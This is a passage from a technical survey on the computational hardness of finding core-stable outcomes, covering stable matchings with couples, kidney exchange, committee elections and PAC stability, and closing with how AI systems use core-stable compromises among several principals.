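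LESS is also built from inexact gadgets, and its repeated doubling magnifies their errors, so the proof requires e to be at most d³. For example, if d is 0.01, e is at most one in a million. Seven doublings raise a difference of 0.01 above 1. They also multiply the initial error of up to 5e by 128, and each doubling adds up to 5e more, but the total error stays below 0.0013.

This rules out a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme unless PPAD is in FP. Such a scheme would accept any e and run in time polynomial in both the size of the game and 1/e. When e is inverse-polynomial, 1/e is polynomial in the size of the game, so the scheme would solve a PPAD-hard problem in polynomial time. The argument does not rule out a weaker scheme that takes, say, n^(1/e) steps on a game of size n, which is polynomial for any fixed e, such as 1%, but not for an e that shrinks as the game grows.

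### Errors of constant size

Hardness for a constant error needs its own proof. In two-player games, finding a Nash equilibrium with inverse-polynomial error is PPAD-hard. But for any constant error, a method that Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta published in 2003 takes only about n^(log n) steps, far fewer than an exponential number. If the constant-error problem were also PPAD-hard, every problem in PPAD would have a similarly fast algorithm.

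Approximate equilibria are harder to find in games with many players. Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2015 that finding one is PPAD-hard for some constant error, but his proof gave no useful value for the constant. Deligkas and colleagues obtained explicit values from Pure-Circuit, the circuit problem with undefined values. They showed that finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every constant error below 1/2 in games where each player has two strategies, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and each payoff depends on only a few other players. An error of 1/2 is trivial to achieve, because a player who chooses between the two strategies with equal probability always gets at least half of the best available payoff.

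The gadgets for preference games are enough to carry constant-error hardness over to those games, although no published paper appears to say so. Let one player stand for each node of a Pure-Circuit instance. Read a value of at most 1/8 as 0, a value of at least 7/8 as 1, and anything in between as undefined. For a PURIFY gate whose input player has value x, the DIFF and DOUBLE gadgets can compute the two outputs

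v = min(1, 4 × max(0, x − 1/8)) and w = min(1, 4 × max(0, x − 1/2)).

If x is at least 3/8, v is 1, and if x is at most 1/2, w is 0. Every x meets at least one of these conditions, so at least one output is always 0 or 1, as the gate requires. For a NOR gate with inputs x and y, a player with both input players on its list keeps 1 − x − y, or 0 if that is negative. Subtracting 1/4 and doubling twice then gives 0 or 1 whenever the NOR rule requires it. The error bounds of Kintali and colleagues imply that the output of either gate is within 70e of its intended value. If e is 0.001, the error is at most 0.07, which is within the margin of 1/8.

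Finding core points also remains hard with a tolerance in the utilities. Suppose that a coalition blocks only if every member gains more than e, for some e below 1. In the hard games with at most three coalitions per player, every utility on offer is 0, 1, 2 or 3. Take an outcome that is stable in this relaxed sense, and round every entry up to a whole number. The players can still attain the rounded outcome, because the coalitions that support the original outcome offer whole-number utilities. Any coalition that blocked the rounded outcome would give each member at least 1 more than the original outcome did, so it would have blocked the original too. The rounded outcome is therefore an exact core point, and the problem stays PPAD-hard even if the tolerance is almost a third of the range of utilities.

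No published result appears to settle whether it is hard to find a fractional stable matching with constant error in its weights, where a player's weights might sum to 1.01 or a contented member might be only 99% full. Kintali and colleagues state that their notion of approximation carries through their later reductions, but they start from errors that shrink as the game grows. Hardness seems likely because the reduction from preference games to matching uses hyperedges of bounded size, but a proof would have to track the errors through that reduction.

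### Changing capacities by a few places

Hospitals that cannot split a post may still be able to create an extra one. Nguyen and Vohra (2018), in *Near-Feasible Stable Matchings with Couples*, proved that in any market with single doctors and couples, hospital capacities can be adjusted slightly so that a stable matching exists. Each hospital's capacity changes by at most two, and total capacity rises by at most four and never falls, regardless of market size.

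In 1984 Alvin Roth published an example with no stable matching, the kind of problem such changes can fix. Hospitals X and Y have one post each. Ann and Bob are a couple who will accept posts only if Ann gets X and Bob gets Y. Carol is single and prefers X to Y. X ranks Ann above Carol, and Y ranks Carol above Bob. If the couple takes both posts, Carol and Y block. If Carol takes X, the couple and both hospitals block, since X prefers Ann and Y is empty. If Carol takes Y, she and the empty X block.

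This has the same structure as the triangle of pairs. The three possible assignments are the couple at X and Y, Carol at X, and Carol at Y. Any two of them conflict because they need the same post or both include Carol, and the preferences form a cycle. Scarf's lemma gives each assignment weight 1/2.

The second stage rounds these weights to 0 or 1. Weights of 0 must stay 0, and if the weights for a doctor or couple sum to 1, they must still sum to 1 after rounding. Each hospital's new capacity is the number of doctors it receives, with dummy doctors representing posts that were empty.

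Any rounding that follows these rules is stable under the new capacities. In the fractional solution, every possible assignment has a member who is at least as well off without it. If that member is a doctor or couple, rounding gives them an option they like at least as much as that assignment. If the member is a hospital, all its posts are filled by assignments it ranks at least as high. Rounding adds no new assignments, and the new capacity keeps the hospital full.

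The remaining task is to keep the capacities close to the originals. The working version of the paper, Nguyen and Vohra (2015), describes a method with slightly weaker bounds of three per hospital and nine in total:

1. Find a hospital where assignments with fractional weights involve at most four posts, and drop its capacity limit. If the limit on the total number of posts is close enough to being safe, the method may drop that instead.
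2. Solve a linear program that fills as many posts as possible under the remaining limits, and fix every weight that comes out as 0 or 1.
3. Repeat until all the weights are 0 or 1.

Once a hospital's limit is dropped, later rounding can change its number of doctors by at most three. For example, four assignments with weight 1/4 each fill one post, and rounding them all up would fill four. A counting argument shows that there is always a limit to drop. A corner of the feasible region has exactly as many fractional weights as independent binding limits. If every remaining hospital had five or more posts involved in fractional assignments, there would be more fractional weights than limits.

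If the method drops X's limit in Roth's example, Carol and Ann both get posts at X, Bob goes to Y, and everyone has their first choice. If it drops Y's limit instead, the couple still gets X and Y, and Carol joins Bob at Y. She would prefer X, but X is full and ranks Ann above her.

These changes can matter to a small hospital. According to the working version, residency programmes in internal medicine range from about four posts to 30, and an additional resident costs about $100,000 on average. The method can be set to leave a hospital's capacity unchanged if no couple applies there. This mainly protects rural hospitals, because couples tend to apply in cities with many hospitals.

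The rounding stage takes polynomial time because it solves at most one linear program for each limit it drops. The worst-case difficulty is in the Scarf stage. Nguyen and Vohra do not consider this a barrier in practice, and note that the Wharton School allocates courses with a scheme that also relies on a fixed-point computation.

### Why a few spare places do not remove the difficulty

Csáji proved in 2026 that searching directly for suitable capacities and a matching, without first finding a fractional solution, is also PPAD-hard. For any fixed r, the task is to find capacities that differ from the originals by at most r at each hospital, and a matching that is stable under them. Being allowed to change capacities adds acceptable solutions, but finding one remains hard even in markets that already have a stable matching at the original capacities, which are the markets used in the proof.

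In the students' gadgets from the previous section, a single place at a university can decide a gate's output, so changing one place could spoil the calculation. Csáji's proof therefore replaces every student with a block of 24r copies who have the same preferences, and multiplies the capacities by 24r. A change of r places then affects only a small part of a block.

A node now has three blocks, with 72r students in total. Its value is 0 if at most 4r of them are away from home, 1 if at least 68r are away, and undefined otherwise. These thresholds allow for students who are in the wrong place only because a capacity has changed.

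The PURIFY gate shows why the blocks need this size. Its university originally had seven places, which would become 168r. Csáji gives it 156r, or six and a half blocks, so that the two definite inputs lead to totals on either side of its capacity:

- If the input is 0, at most 4r students arrive, and the six home programmes hold at most 25r each. The total is at most 154r. The university has at least 155r places after any allowed change, so it is not full and has no reason to turn away the output students.
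- If the input is 1, at least 65r students arrive. Suppose some output student were still at home. The university ranks the reserves above the output students, so the four programmes with reserves would hold at least 23r students each. One more output student would have to be at a programme without reserves. The total would be at least 157r + 1, but the university has at most 157r places. All the output students must therefore be away.

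For r = 2, each block has 48 students and the university has 312 places. The two totals, 308 and 315, fall outside the permitted range of 310 to 314 places.

The NOR gate has similar margins, so any answer within the allowance gives a solution to the Pure-Circuit instance. The problem remains PPAD-hard under Nguyen and Vohra's exact bounds of two per hospital and four in total, even if no hospital has more than 432 posts and no couple lists more than two pairs of hospitals.

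The allowance in this theorem is small relative to the largest capacities, which are 216r. The proof therefore also covers changes of up to 1/216 of each capacity, just under 0.5%. It does not show whether the problem stays hard if every hospital can change its capacity by 10%.

Restricting the couples' preferences can make near-feasible matchings easy to find. *Couples can be tractable* (Csáji, Manlove and colleagues, 2023) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that changes each capacity by at most one. It requires that a couple is better off whenever one member moves to a hospital that member prefers, and that a couple accepts any combination of hospitals that the two members accept individually. The couples in the hardness proof violate the second condition, because they may accept university U with its programme p and university V with its programme s, but never U with s.

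A near-feasible matching is stable only if the hospitals accept their new capacities. A hospital that loses two posts could refuse the change and use those posts to hire doctors who prefer it to their assigned places. *Near-Feasible Stable Matchings* (2026) studies such incentives in markets where players match in pairs and may have several partners. It also discusses "almost-stable" matchings, which keep the capacities and tolerate some blocking pairs. It notes that most problems of computing these matchings have no efficient algorithm under standard assumptions, even in very restricted settings.

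### Adding kidney donors

In kidney exchange, the extra capacity can come from outside the game. An exchange lets patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. *Core-Stable Kidney Exchange via Altruistic Donors* (Csáji and Nguyen, 2026) models each hospital or country as a player that owns many patient-donor pairs and wants to get kidneys for as many of its own patients as possible. A coalition blocks an exchange if it could use its own pairs to give every member more transplants. The core can be empty because transplants are indivisible and payments are prohibited.

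An altruistic donor gives a kidney without bringing a patient who needs one. If such donors register with the central platform, their kidneys are available to the common exchange but not to a coalition that leaves it. Csáji and Nguyen ask how many of these donors the platform needs for a core-stable exchange.

In the worst case, the number of donors needed grows in proportion to the size of the market. In one construction, three organisations own 18a pairs each, and the pairs form 12a separate groups of three or five. Any two pairs in the same group can swap, so one patient in every group must miss out, or 12a in total. The two worst-off organisations account for at least 8a of these patients, but could reduce that number to 6a by leaving together. To keep them, the platform has to bring the overall total down to about 9a, which takes about 3a donors, or one for every 18 pairs.

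With that many donors, the computation doesn't have to be hard. If the platform finds a donor for every patient who would otherwise miss out, every organisation gets the most it could want, so no coalition can gain. This simple policy uses at most a constant factor more donors than necessary in the worst case. A better method is worthwhile only in markets where far fewer donors would be enough.

Such markets may be typical. When only two pairs can swap at a time, the platform never needs more donors than the largest number of independent odd cycles, which are loops with an odd number of pairs that share no pairs and have no possible swaps between them. A random market is unlikely to contain many independent odd cycles. Csáji and Nguyen show that if there is a fixed number of patient types and each possible transplant between types has a fixed probability, the number of donors needed grows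 only logarithmically with the number of pairs. The same holds for longer exchanges up to any fixed length.

Their proof adapts Nguyen and Vohra's two stages. Scarf's lemma gives a fractional exchange in which every coalition has a member who could not get more by leaving. If that member's fractional total is 7.6 transplants, the coalition can offer it at most seven, because transplants come in whole numbers. So if every organisation gets at least its fractional total rounded down, no coalition can make all its members better off by leaving. If rounding the exchange leaves an organisation short of that number, the platform uses donors to make up the difference.

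This does not give a polynomial-time algorithm. The matrix for Scarf's lemma has a column for every combination of transplant numbers that each coalition could achieve, so its size can grow exponentially with the number of organisations. Csáji and Nguyen acknowledge that their guarantees do not directly lead to a practical algorithm. There appears to be no published proof that finding a stable exchange with few donors is PPAD-hard, so its exact complexity is open.

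The simulations used integer programming, which has no polynomial-time guarantee but solved large instances efficiently on ordinary hardware. In 1,439 of 1,440 simulated markets, there was a core-stable exchange with the largest possible number of transplants, without any extra donors. But a selection rule modelled on the priorities of real programmes produced an unstable exchange in up to 35% of markets in some settings. Adding at most three donors made a stable choice possible in every case, without changing the programme's priorities.

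## Cases and approximations that can be computed

The problem remains hard even when small errors in the weights and a few spare places are allowed. Restricting which coalitions may form can make it easy, as with network and subtree hypergraphs when each player has one place. A core point is also easy to find when there are few players, when their preferences are compatible, or when they can pay one another or share a divisible budget. When an exact answer is too hard to compute or doesn't exist, some methods find outcomes that few coalitions can block.

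### A handful of players

Scarf's lemma guarantees a set of m columns that is both a feasible basis and a subordinating set, where m is the number of players. With few players, a computer can try every set of m columns. For each set, it solves m linear equations to check whether the set is a feasible basis, and compares every column with the floors to check whether the set is subordinating.

With 5 players and 100 columns there are 75,287,520 sets, which a laptop can test in minutes. With 20 players and 1,000 columns there are about 3.4 × 10^41, which would take around 10^25 years at a billion sets a second. For any fixed number of players, the number of sets grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of columns, so the method takes polynomial time. It works for any preferences and any list of coalitions, and its only limitation is the size of the games it can handle.

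Scarf's algorithm has a better bound in this case. Its feasible basis always contains column 1 and shares its other m − 1 columns with the subordinating set. At most two columns can complete those m − 1 columns to a subordinating set, so each choice of shared columns gives at most two positions. The algorithm never visits a position twice, so with 5 players and 100 columns it visits at most 7,528,752 positions, a tenth of the number of five-column sets. With 20 players and 1,000 columns, the bound is still about 1.4 × 10^40.

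### Players who agree on the best coalition

In a hedonic game, players care only about which coalition they belong to, and each player belongs to exactly one. If all the members of some coalition like it best, that coalition can form at once, because none of them would leave it. The same step then applies to the remaining players and the coalitions they can form among themselves.

Here is an example with four players, who all like being alone least:

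| Player | Choices, in order |
|---|---|
| A | AB, ABC, AD |
| B | AB, BC, ABC |
| C | BC, CD, ABC |
| D | AD, CD |

A and B both like AB best, so AB forms. BC and AD are then no longer available, so C and D form CD, their best remaining choice. No coalition blocks this outcome. A and B already have their favourite coalition, so neither would join another, and C and D have the best coalition they can form without them.

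A game has the top-coalition property if every group of players contains a coalition that all its members like at least as much as any other coalition within the group. For example, a game has this property if every coalition splits its earnings equally, because the coalition with the highest earnings per head in any group is then the favourite of all its members. *Noise Robust Core-Stable Coalitions of Hedonic Games* (2021) cites work by Banerjee and colleagues on the core of simple hedonic games with this property.

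The procedure can be run without first checking whether the property holds, a check that could require examining every group of players. It either finds a stable partition or stops without finding one. It takes at most one round per player, and each round needs one pass through the list of coalitions.

The procedure requires that preferences not run in a circle, so the triangle of pairs stops it in the first round. A stable partition may still exist when the procedure stops. For example, suppose four players form a ring in which only neighbours can pair up, and A prefers B, B prefers C, C prefers D and D prefers A. No pair is the favourite of both its members, yet AB and CD are stable together because B would rather have C, who prefers D, and D would rather have A, who prefers B.

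Ishizuka and Kamiyama's procedure for fractional matching starts the same way. Each player belongs to at most two coalitions, so when the procedure gets stuck, it can finish with weights of 1/2.

### Preference games without one-sided circles

Kintali and colleagues found a similar easy case among preference games, in which each player spreads one unit of weight over itself and the players it prefers to itself. They call a game symmetric if the players can be ordered so that, whenever a later player prefers an earlier one to itself, the earlier player also prefers the later one to itself. One-sided preferences therefore always run from earlier to later players and cannot form a cycle. This excludes the three-player cycle with the lists (B, A), (C, B) and (A, C), and the odd cycle that the hardness proof uses to halve numbers.

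Every symmetric game has an equilibrium in which all weights are 0 or 1. For the bloggers in the original paper, this means that each player either writes all its own posts or copies everything from one writer. An algorithm can find such an equilibrium by going through the players from last to first. When it reaches an undecided player, that player becomes a writer, and every undecided player who prefers that writer to itself becomes a copier. At the end, each copier copies from its favourite writer.

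Every copier prefers at least one writer to itself. No writer prefers another writer to itself. If it preferred a later writer, it would have become a copier. If it preferred an earlier writer, the earlier writer would have preferred it in return and become a copier.

Kintali and colleagues go through the players in the opposite order, from first to last, which works only if all preferences are mutual. Suppose player 1 prefers player 2 to itself and player 2 prefers nobody to itself. This game meets their definition, but under their order player 1 becomes a writer and player 2 a copier, although player 2 would rather write. Reversing the order corrects the procedure, and their theorem still holds.

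### Payments between players

If the players can pay one another, finding a core point becomes a linear program. The program has one variable per player, the payment u_i ≥ 0. It minimises the total payment while requiring that the members of each listed coalition S together receive at least v(S), the total that S can earn. For the triangle where each pair can earn 3, it returns the core outcome described earlier, 1.5 for each player.

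Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. Here the dual maximizes the sum of δ(S)·v(S) over balanced collections. In the listed problem, all the players together can attain whatever a balanced collection supports, so they can always attain the smallest total that gives every coalition S at least v(S). Kintali and colleagues note that this use of the Bondareva–Shapley theorem gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

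This method is unavailable where payments are prohibited, as in kidney exchange.

### A divisible budget that everyone shares

Core points are also easy to compute in some games without payments between players. Suppose n players must divide a budget of 1 among several public projects, each of which can receive any amount. Each player has a linear utility, which is the sum, over all projects, of the amount spent on the project times the value the player places on each unit spent there. All values are at least 0, and each player places a positive value on at least one project. A coalition of s players may spend only its proportional share, s/n. It blocks a plan if it can use that share to give each of its members more utility than the plan does.

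This game is balanced. For any balanced collection, a combined plan can be formed by multiplying each coalition's plan by the coalition's weight and adding the results. The weights of the coalitions containing each player sum to 1, so the combined plan costs exactly the whole budget and gives every player at least the utility that all of that player's coalitions guarantee. A core point therefore exists by Scarf's theorem, but maximising the product of the players' utilities is a much quicker way to find one.

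Let x be a plan that maximises the product. Every player has positive utility under x, since otherwise the product would be 0. Maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of the utilities.

Now let y be any other plan for the whole budget, and move a small fraction t of the spending from x to y. Player i's utility becomes

(1 − t) × u_i(x) + t × u_i(y).

At t = 0, the sum of the logarithms changes at a rate equal to the sum over all players of u_i(y)/u_i(x) − 1. The rate cannot be positive, because x is optimal. So, for every plan y,

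sum over all players of u_i(y)/u_i(x) ≤ n.

Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues (2026), in *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions*, call a plan with this property proportionally fair.

Suppose that a coalition of s players could block x with a plan z that costs s/n. Multiply all the spending in z by n/s to get a plan y for the whole budget. Each member of the coalition then has

u_i(y) = (n/s) × u_i(z) > (n/s) × u_i(x).

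The members' ratios alone add up to more than s × n/s = n, which contradicts the inequality. So no coalition blocks x.

*Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps* (Kroer and Peters, 2025) gives an example with four players and three projects. Player 1 values only project 1, player 2 values projects 1 and 3, player 3 values projects 1 and 2, and player 4 values projects 2 and 3. Each player gets a utility of 1 per unit spent on a project they value. The best plan spends about 64% of the budget on project 1 and 18% on each of the others, so the players' utilities are 0.64, 0.82, 0.82 and 0.36. Players 1, 2 and 3 could leave with three quarters of the budget and spend it all on project 1, but the utilities of players 2 and 3 would then fall from 0.82 to 0.75.

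The share of project 2 is (7 − √17)/16, which is irrational. No algorithm can write this plan out in full as fractions or decimals, so a fast algorithm here is one that gets within any chosen error of it. A simple procedure does this. In each round, every player divides an equal share of the budget among the projects in proportion to the utility that each project gave that player in the previous round. If spending in the example starts equal, the share of project 1 rises from 33% to 50%, 58% and then 62% over three rounds. Kroer and Peters prove that after t rounds with m projects, the gap to the optimum is at most of the order of log(m)/t.

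### Where the proof needs linear utilities

Because a concave function never rises above its tangent, the first half of the proof also works for concave utilities, under which each further unit of spending adds no more utility than the one before. The second half also requires the members' utilities to rise by a factor of n/s when the coalition's plan is scaled up by that factor. Linear utilities have this property, as do some others. *Fisher Meets Lindahl* (2025) shows that maximising the product gives a Lindahl equilibrium, a market outcome that lies in the core, for all concave utilities that double whenever all spending doubles.

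The argument can fail if even one project has a spending limit. Suppose that two players share a budget of 1. Player 1 values a garden at 5 per unit and a workshop at 1 per unit, and the garden can use at most 0.2. Player 2 values only a playground, at 1 per unit. The product of the utilities is largest when the garden gets 0.2, the playground 0.8 and the workshop nothing, which gives player 1 a utility of 1. Player 1 blocks this outcome, because with half the budget player 1 alone could put 0.2 into the garden and 0.3 into the workshop, for a utility of 1.3. The argument fails because doubling this plan would put 0.4 into the garden, which is more than the garden can use.

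The game with limits is still balanced, so it has a core point, and a Lindahl equilibrium gives one. In this equilibrium, each player faces personal prices for the projects and can spend an equal share of the budget. All players choose the same plan, and the players' prices for one unit of any project add up to at most 1. If a coalition preferred another plan, then at these prices that plan would cost each member more than their share. The plan's total cost would therefore exceed the coalition's budget.

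*The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem* (2016) pointed out that computing a Lindahl equilibrium is enough to find a core point. Computing one when projects have limits was an open problem until Kroer and Peters found a convex program for it. Its variables are the amounts of each player's share that go to each project. Solving it gives an equilibrium to within an error e in time polynomial in the input size and log(1/e). The method also works for utilities that are sums of concave, piecewise-linear functions of the spending on each project.

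*Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types* (2026) gives an algorithm for finding a plan that no coalition can block but that may exceed the budget by e. It describes computing an exact core plan efficiently as a long-standing open problem.

Some authors define blocking differently, letting a coalition use the whole budget but multiplying the resulting utilities by s/n. Kroer and Peters note that maximising the product then finds a core point for all concave utilities, since the first half of the proof is enough. For utilities that are concave but not linear, this definition gives a much weaker guarantee.

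All these results depend on the coalition's share. Here, a coalition's power follows from its size alone, whereas in a general game the list can give a coalition any powers, and the hardness proof uses this freedom to build its gadgets. The results also require that nobody dislikes any of the projects. Cookson and colleagues argue that the usual definition of the core makes no sense for burdens such as landfills, because a coalition that chooses its own outcome makes everyone else worse off.

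### Committees and approximate cores

Many public projects cannot be built in part. In the standard model for such choices, n voters elect a committee with k seats. A coalition may propose a smaller committee, with one seat for every n/k of its members. The coalition blocks the elected committee if all its members prefer its proposal.

If voters rank the candidates and judge a committee by the member they rank highest, there may be no stable committee. *Group Fairness in Committee Selection* (2019) gives an example with cyclic preferences, six voters, six candidates and three seats. One such example has two groups of three voters. The first group ranks candidates a, b and c at the top, in the orders abc, bca and cab, and the second does the same with d, e and f. With three seats, at least one of these sets of candidates gets at most one seat. If a is the only candidate elected from the first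 set, two voters in the first group prefer c, and two voters are enough to claim a seat.

*Approximately Stable Committee Selection* (Jiang, Munagala and Wang, 2019) relaxes the core by requiring larger coalitions to block a committee. With n voters and k seats, a committee is c-approximately stable if no coalition can block it when a coalition needs c × n/k voters for each seat it proposes to fill. The paper proves that a 32-approximately stable committee exists for all monotone preferences, meaning that no voter objects to adding members. In general, no factor below 2 can be guaranteed, even for rankings.

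Their proof starts from a lottery over committees. For each rival proposal, the expected number of voters who prefer it to the committee drawn is less than twice the number that the exact definition allows. Some committee in the lottery must then be reasonably good for a fixed fraction of the voters. They select that committee, set those voters aside, and repeat the step for the remaining voters with fewer seats. The final committee combines the selected committees.

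A factor of 32 guarantees little in practice. It means a group needs 32 times the usual number of voters to claim a seat, so with fewer than 32 seats even all the voters together are too few, and every committee qualifies. For rankings, *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (2024) lowered the factor to 9.8217, so the guarantee can exclude some committees once there are at least ten seats. *Winning in the Limit* (2026) reports a newer method based on market equilibria. It improves a related result by reducing from six to five the number of candidates needed so that a majority prefers one of them to any given outsider.

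Another kind of approximation keeps coalitions at their normal size but counts a deviation only if it gives members a larger gain in utility. *Approximate Core for Committee Selection via Multilinear Extension and Market Clearing* (2021) proves that if utilities are additive, there is a committee from which no coalition can deviate and give every member at least 9.27 times their current utility, with a small allowance for one extra candidate. The proof rounds a Lindahl equilibrium, which nobody could compute efficiently at the time. The paper also gives a polynomial-time algorithm that avoids the equilibrium, with a factor of 67.37. Kroer and Peters have since shown how to compute the equilibrium efficiently, up to a small error.

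Maximising a product is less reliable when choices are indivisible. *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods* (2018) gets good approximations from a smoothed version of the product under some constraints. It also shows that no fixed version gives a good approximation when projects have different costs and share one budget.

### An exact algorithm for approval ballots

On an approval ballot, each voter approves some of the candidates and prefers committees that contain more of the candidates they approve. The constant approximation factor for this case fell from 16 to 3.651, which *Computation of Approximately Stable Committees in Approval-based Elections* (2025) achieved in expected polynomial time, and then to 2. *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (Becker, Greger and Peters, September 2026) made these approximations unnecessary by proving that an exactly stable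 committee always exists and giving a polynomial-time algorithm for finding one.

They look for a committee together with a set of payments that proves its stability. Each voter has one unit of money, pays some of it to elected candidates whom the voter approves, and keeps the rest in reserve. The payments must meet three further conditions:

- A voter's reserve is at least as large as any of that voter's payments.
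- No elected candidate receives more than n/k in total.
- The supporters of any losing candidate hold less than n/k in reserve between them.

Suppose that such payments exist but a coalition S could block with a proposal T. We charge each member of S the original payment for every approved candidate in T who is already on the committee, and the member's full reserve for every approved newcomer. Each member approves at least one more candidate in T than on the committee, so the approved newcomers outnumber the approved candidates the member loses. The charge for each newcomer is at least the original payment for any lost candidate, and the extra newcomer accounts for the reserve. Each member therefore pays at least 1, and the coalition's total payment is at least its size. Each candidate in T receives at most n/k, and each newcomer receives less than n/k, so the total is less than T's size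 times n/k. The coalition is therefore too small to claim as many seats as T has candidates.

An older rule, proportional approval voting, comes close to providing such payments. It scores each voter's first approved winner 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, and elects the committee with the highest total. Becker and colleagues show how it can fail with four voters and eight seats. Voters 1 and 2 both approve c1 and c2, voter 1 also approves c3, and voter 2 also approves c4. Voters 3 and 4 both approve six other candidates. One of the highest-scoring committees consists of c1, c2 and those six. But voters 1 and 2 are half the electorate, so they can claim four seats. With c1 to c4, each would have three approved winners instead of two. If each voter splits one unit equally among their approved winners and the reserve, c1 receives 1/3 from each of its two supporters, and the total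 of 2/3 exceeds the limit of 1/2.

The new rule allows unequal payments and scores how evenly each voter's money is spread. When the payments are equal, the score is the same as in the older rule. If the supporters of a losing candidate hold at least n/k in reserve, adding that candidate raises the total score by at least n/k. Removing some member of the enlarged committee then lowers the total score by at most n/(k + 1). The swap therefore raises the score by at least n/(k(k + 1)), so a committee that no swap improves by this much must be stable.

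The algorithm starts with any committee and makes swaps that each raise its score by at least half this amount. With ten seats it needs at most 644 swaps, however many voters there are, and it finds each one by solving linear programs. Finding the committee with the highest score is NP-hard, but a committee can be stable without having the highest score.

Checking whether a given committee is in the core is coNP-complete. Becker and colleagues made the problem easier by requiring a stronger kind of stability, against coalitions that voters can join in part and that can propose fractions of candidates. The payments prove this stability, and a linear program can check whether suitable payments exist.

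They report that GPT-6 Astra found the rule and the proof in a long interactive session, and that they then verified and rewrote the argument. A proof in Lean confirms that a stable committee exists. The result covers only approval ballots with candidates of equal cost, and the six-voter example shows that it cannot extend to rankings.

### Coalitions drawn at random

With many players, there are too many coalitions to list them all or collect their members' preferences. One response is to accept an outcome that a random coalition is unlikely to block. *Forming Probably Stable Communities with Limited Interactions* (2018) describes this notion for hedonic games. Coalitions are drawn from a fixed probability distribution, which may be unknown. A partition is e-PAC stable (PAC is short for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory) if a coalition drawn from the distribution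 blocks it with probability at most e. Given a sample of coalitions and their members' preferences, the algorithm must find such a partition with high probability.

A modest sample of coalitions is enough, as a rough count shows. There are at most n^n partitions of n players. If a random coalition blocks a given partition with probability above e, the chance that none of r sampled coalitions blocks it is less than (1 − e)^r. The chance that no sampled coalition blocks at least one such partition is therefore less than n^n(1 − e)^r. With 20 players and e = 5%, 1,291 samples from the 1,048,575 possible coalitions keep this chance below 1%.

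*A Learning Framework for Distribution-Based Game-Theoretic Solution Concepts* (2019) proves that the required sample grows only in proportion to n when e and the risk are fixed. Learning theory bounds the sample in terms of the size of the largest set of coalitions such that, for every subset, some partition is blocked by the coalitions in that subset and no others in the set. For any coalition S in such a set, some partition is therefore blocked by every coalition in the set except S. Some member of S refuses to join S but would join every other coalition in the set containing them, so S is that member's least favourite coalition in the set. Each player has at most one least favourite, so the set contains at most n coalitions. The argument uses only each player's threshold for joining, so it also applies to core points of games given as lists.

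These bounds cover only the number of samples, not the computation needed to find an outcome that no sampled coalition blocks. *A Learning Framework for Distribution-Based Game-Theoretic Solution Concepts* proves that a class of hedonic games has an efficient method of this kind exactly when that task has a fast algorithm. For a balanced game, the task is to find a core point for the sampled coalitions. Such a point stays attainable in the full game, because further coalitions only add to what all the players can attain together. Scarf's algorithm can find one, but, as usual, its path may be very long.

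Sampling shortens the list of coalitions but does not remove the hardness, because some hard games already have short lists. In Csáji's hard unimodular games, a stable matching always exists and each player belongs to at most three coalitions. Including the single players, n players have at most 4n coalitions. If one of these is drawn uniformly at random, any coalition that blocks a partition is drawn with probability at least 1/(4n). When e is just below 1/(4n), an e-PAC stable partition must therefore be exactly stable. A method that found e-PAC stable partitions in time polynomial in n and 1/e would thus solve a PPAD-complete problem with high probability.

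The argument does not apply when the tolerance e is fixed. For example, with 100 players and 400 listed coalitions, a tolerance of 1% allows up to four coalitions to block. No published result appears to settle whether finding such an outcome is hard in general.

Fast algorithms exist for some classes of games, including those in which the network of possible interactions is a tree. For games with side payments, Balcan (2015) showed in *Learning Cooperative Games* that polynomially many samples are enough to find payoffs that are likely to be stable, provided the game itself is efficiently learnable. For games without side payments, *PAC learning and stabilizing Hedonic Games* (2023) describes the goal as very hard to achieve, even though the usual definition lets an algorithm report that the core is empty.

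The guarantee suits settings in which coalitions form through chance meetings that resemble the sample. But a group that deliberately searches for a profitable deviation may find one that the distribution sampled almost never produces.

### Guarantees and running times

| Restriction or relaxation | Guarantee | Running time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of players, m | Exact core point | At most of the order of n^m column sets, for n columns | Direct count |
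| A top coalition in every round | Exact, whole coalitions | One pass through the list per round, at most one round per player | Banerjee and colleagues |
| Symmetric preference game | Exact equilibrium, weights 0 or 1 | Polynomial | Kintali and colleagues |
| Side payments | Exact core point | Polynomial, one linear program | Bondareva; Shapley |
| Divisible budget, linear utilities, with or without limits on projects | Core point up to an error e | Polynomial in input size and log(1/e) | Kroer and Peters |
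| Committee, approval ballots | Exact core | Polynomial | Becker and colleagues |
| Committee, rankings | Stable if coalitions must be 9.8217 times larger | Existence result | *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* |
| Committee, any monotone preferences | Stable if coalitions must be 32 times larger | Existence result, efficient in some settings | Jiang and colleagues |
| Coalitions drawn from a distribution | A random coalition blocks with probability at most e | Sample proportional to n for fixed e, then a search that can be PPAD-hard | *A Learning Framework for Distribution-Based Game-Theoretic Solution Concepts* |

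## What the hardness means for an AI system asked for a core-stable compromise

An AI system often acts for many people or organisations at once, and these principals may want different things from it. One way to reconcile them is to look for a compromise in the core, where no group of principals would do better by withdrawing and making its own arrangement. Researchers have built systems on this idea, mostly by choosing versions of the problem that are easy to solve.

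### Where AI researchers have used the core

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) uses the core to write statements on disputed issues. It represents each person by a language model prompted with that person's written opinion. The person's utility for a statement is the probability that the prompted model would write it. The method finds the lottery over possible statements that maximises the product of everyone's expected utilities. The lottery's probability replaces the divisible budget in the previous section, so no coalition can use its proportional share to block the lottery.

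For n people and m statements of L tokens (words or pieces of words), the work grows in proportion to n × m × L, plus n × m divided by the permitted error. The obstacle is m, because even two options for each of 50 tokens give 2^50 statements, or about 10^15. Blair and Larson therefore suggest building a shortlist of far fewer statements from longer chunks of text. The lottery is then in the core relative to this shortlist, but they prove that the product of utilities can fall by an arbitrarily large factor if the shortlist omits the statements that everyone likes.

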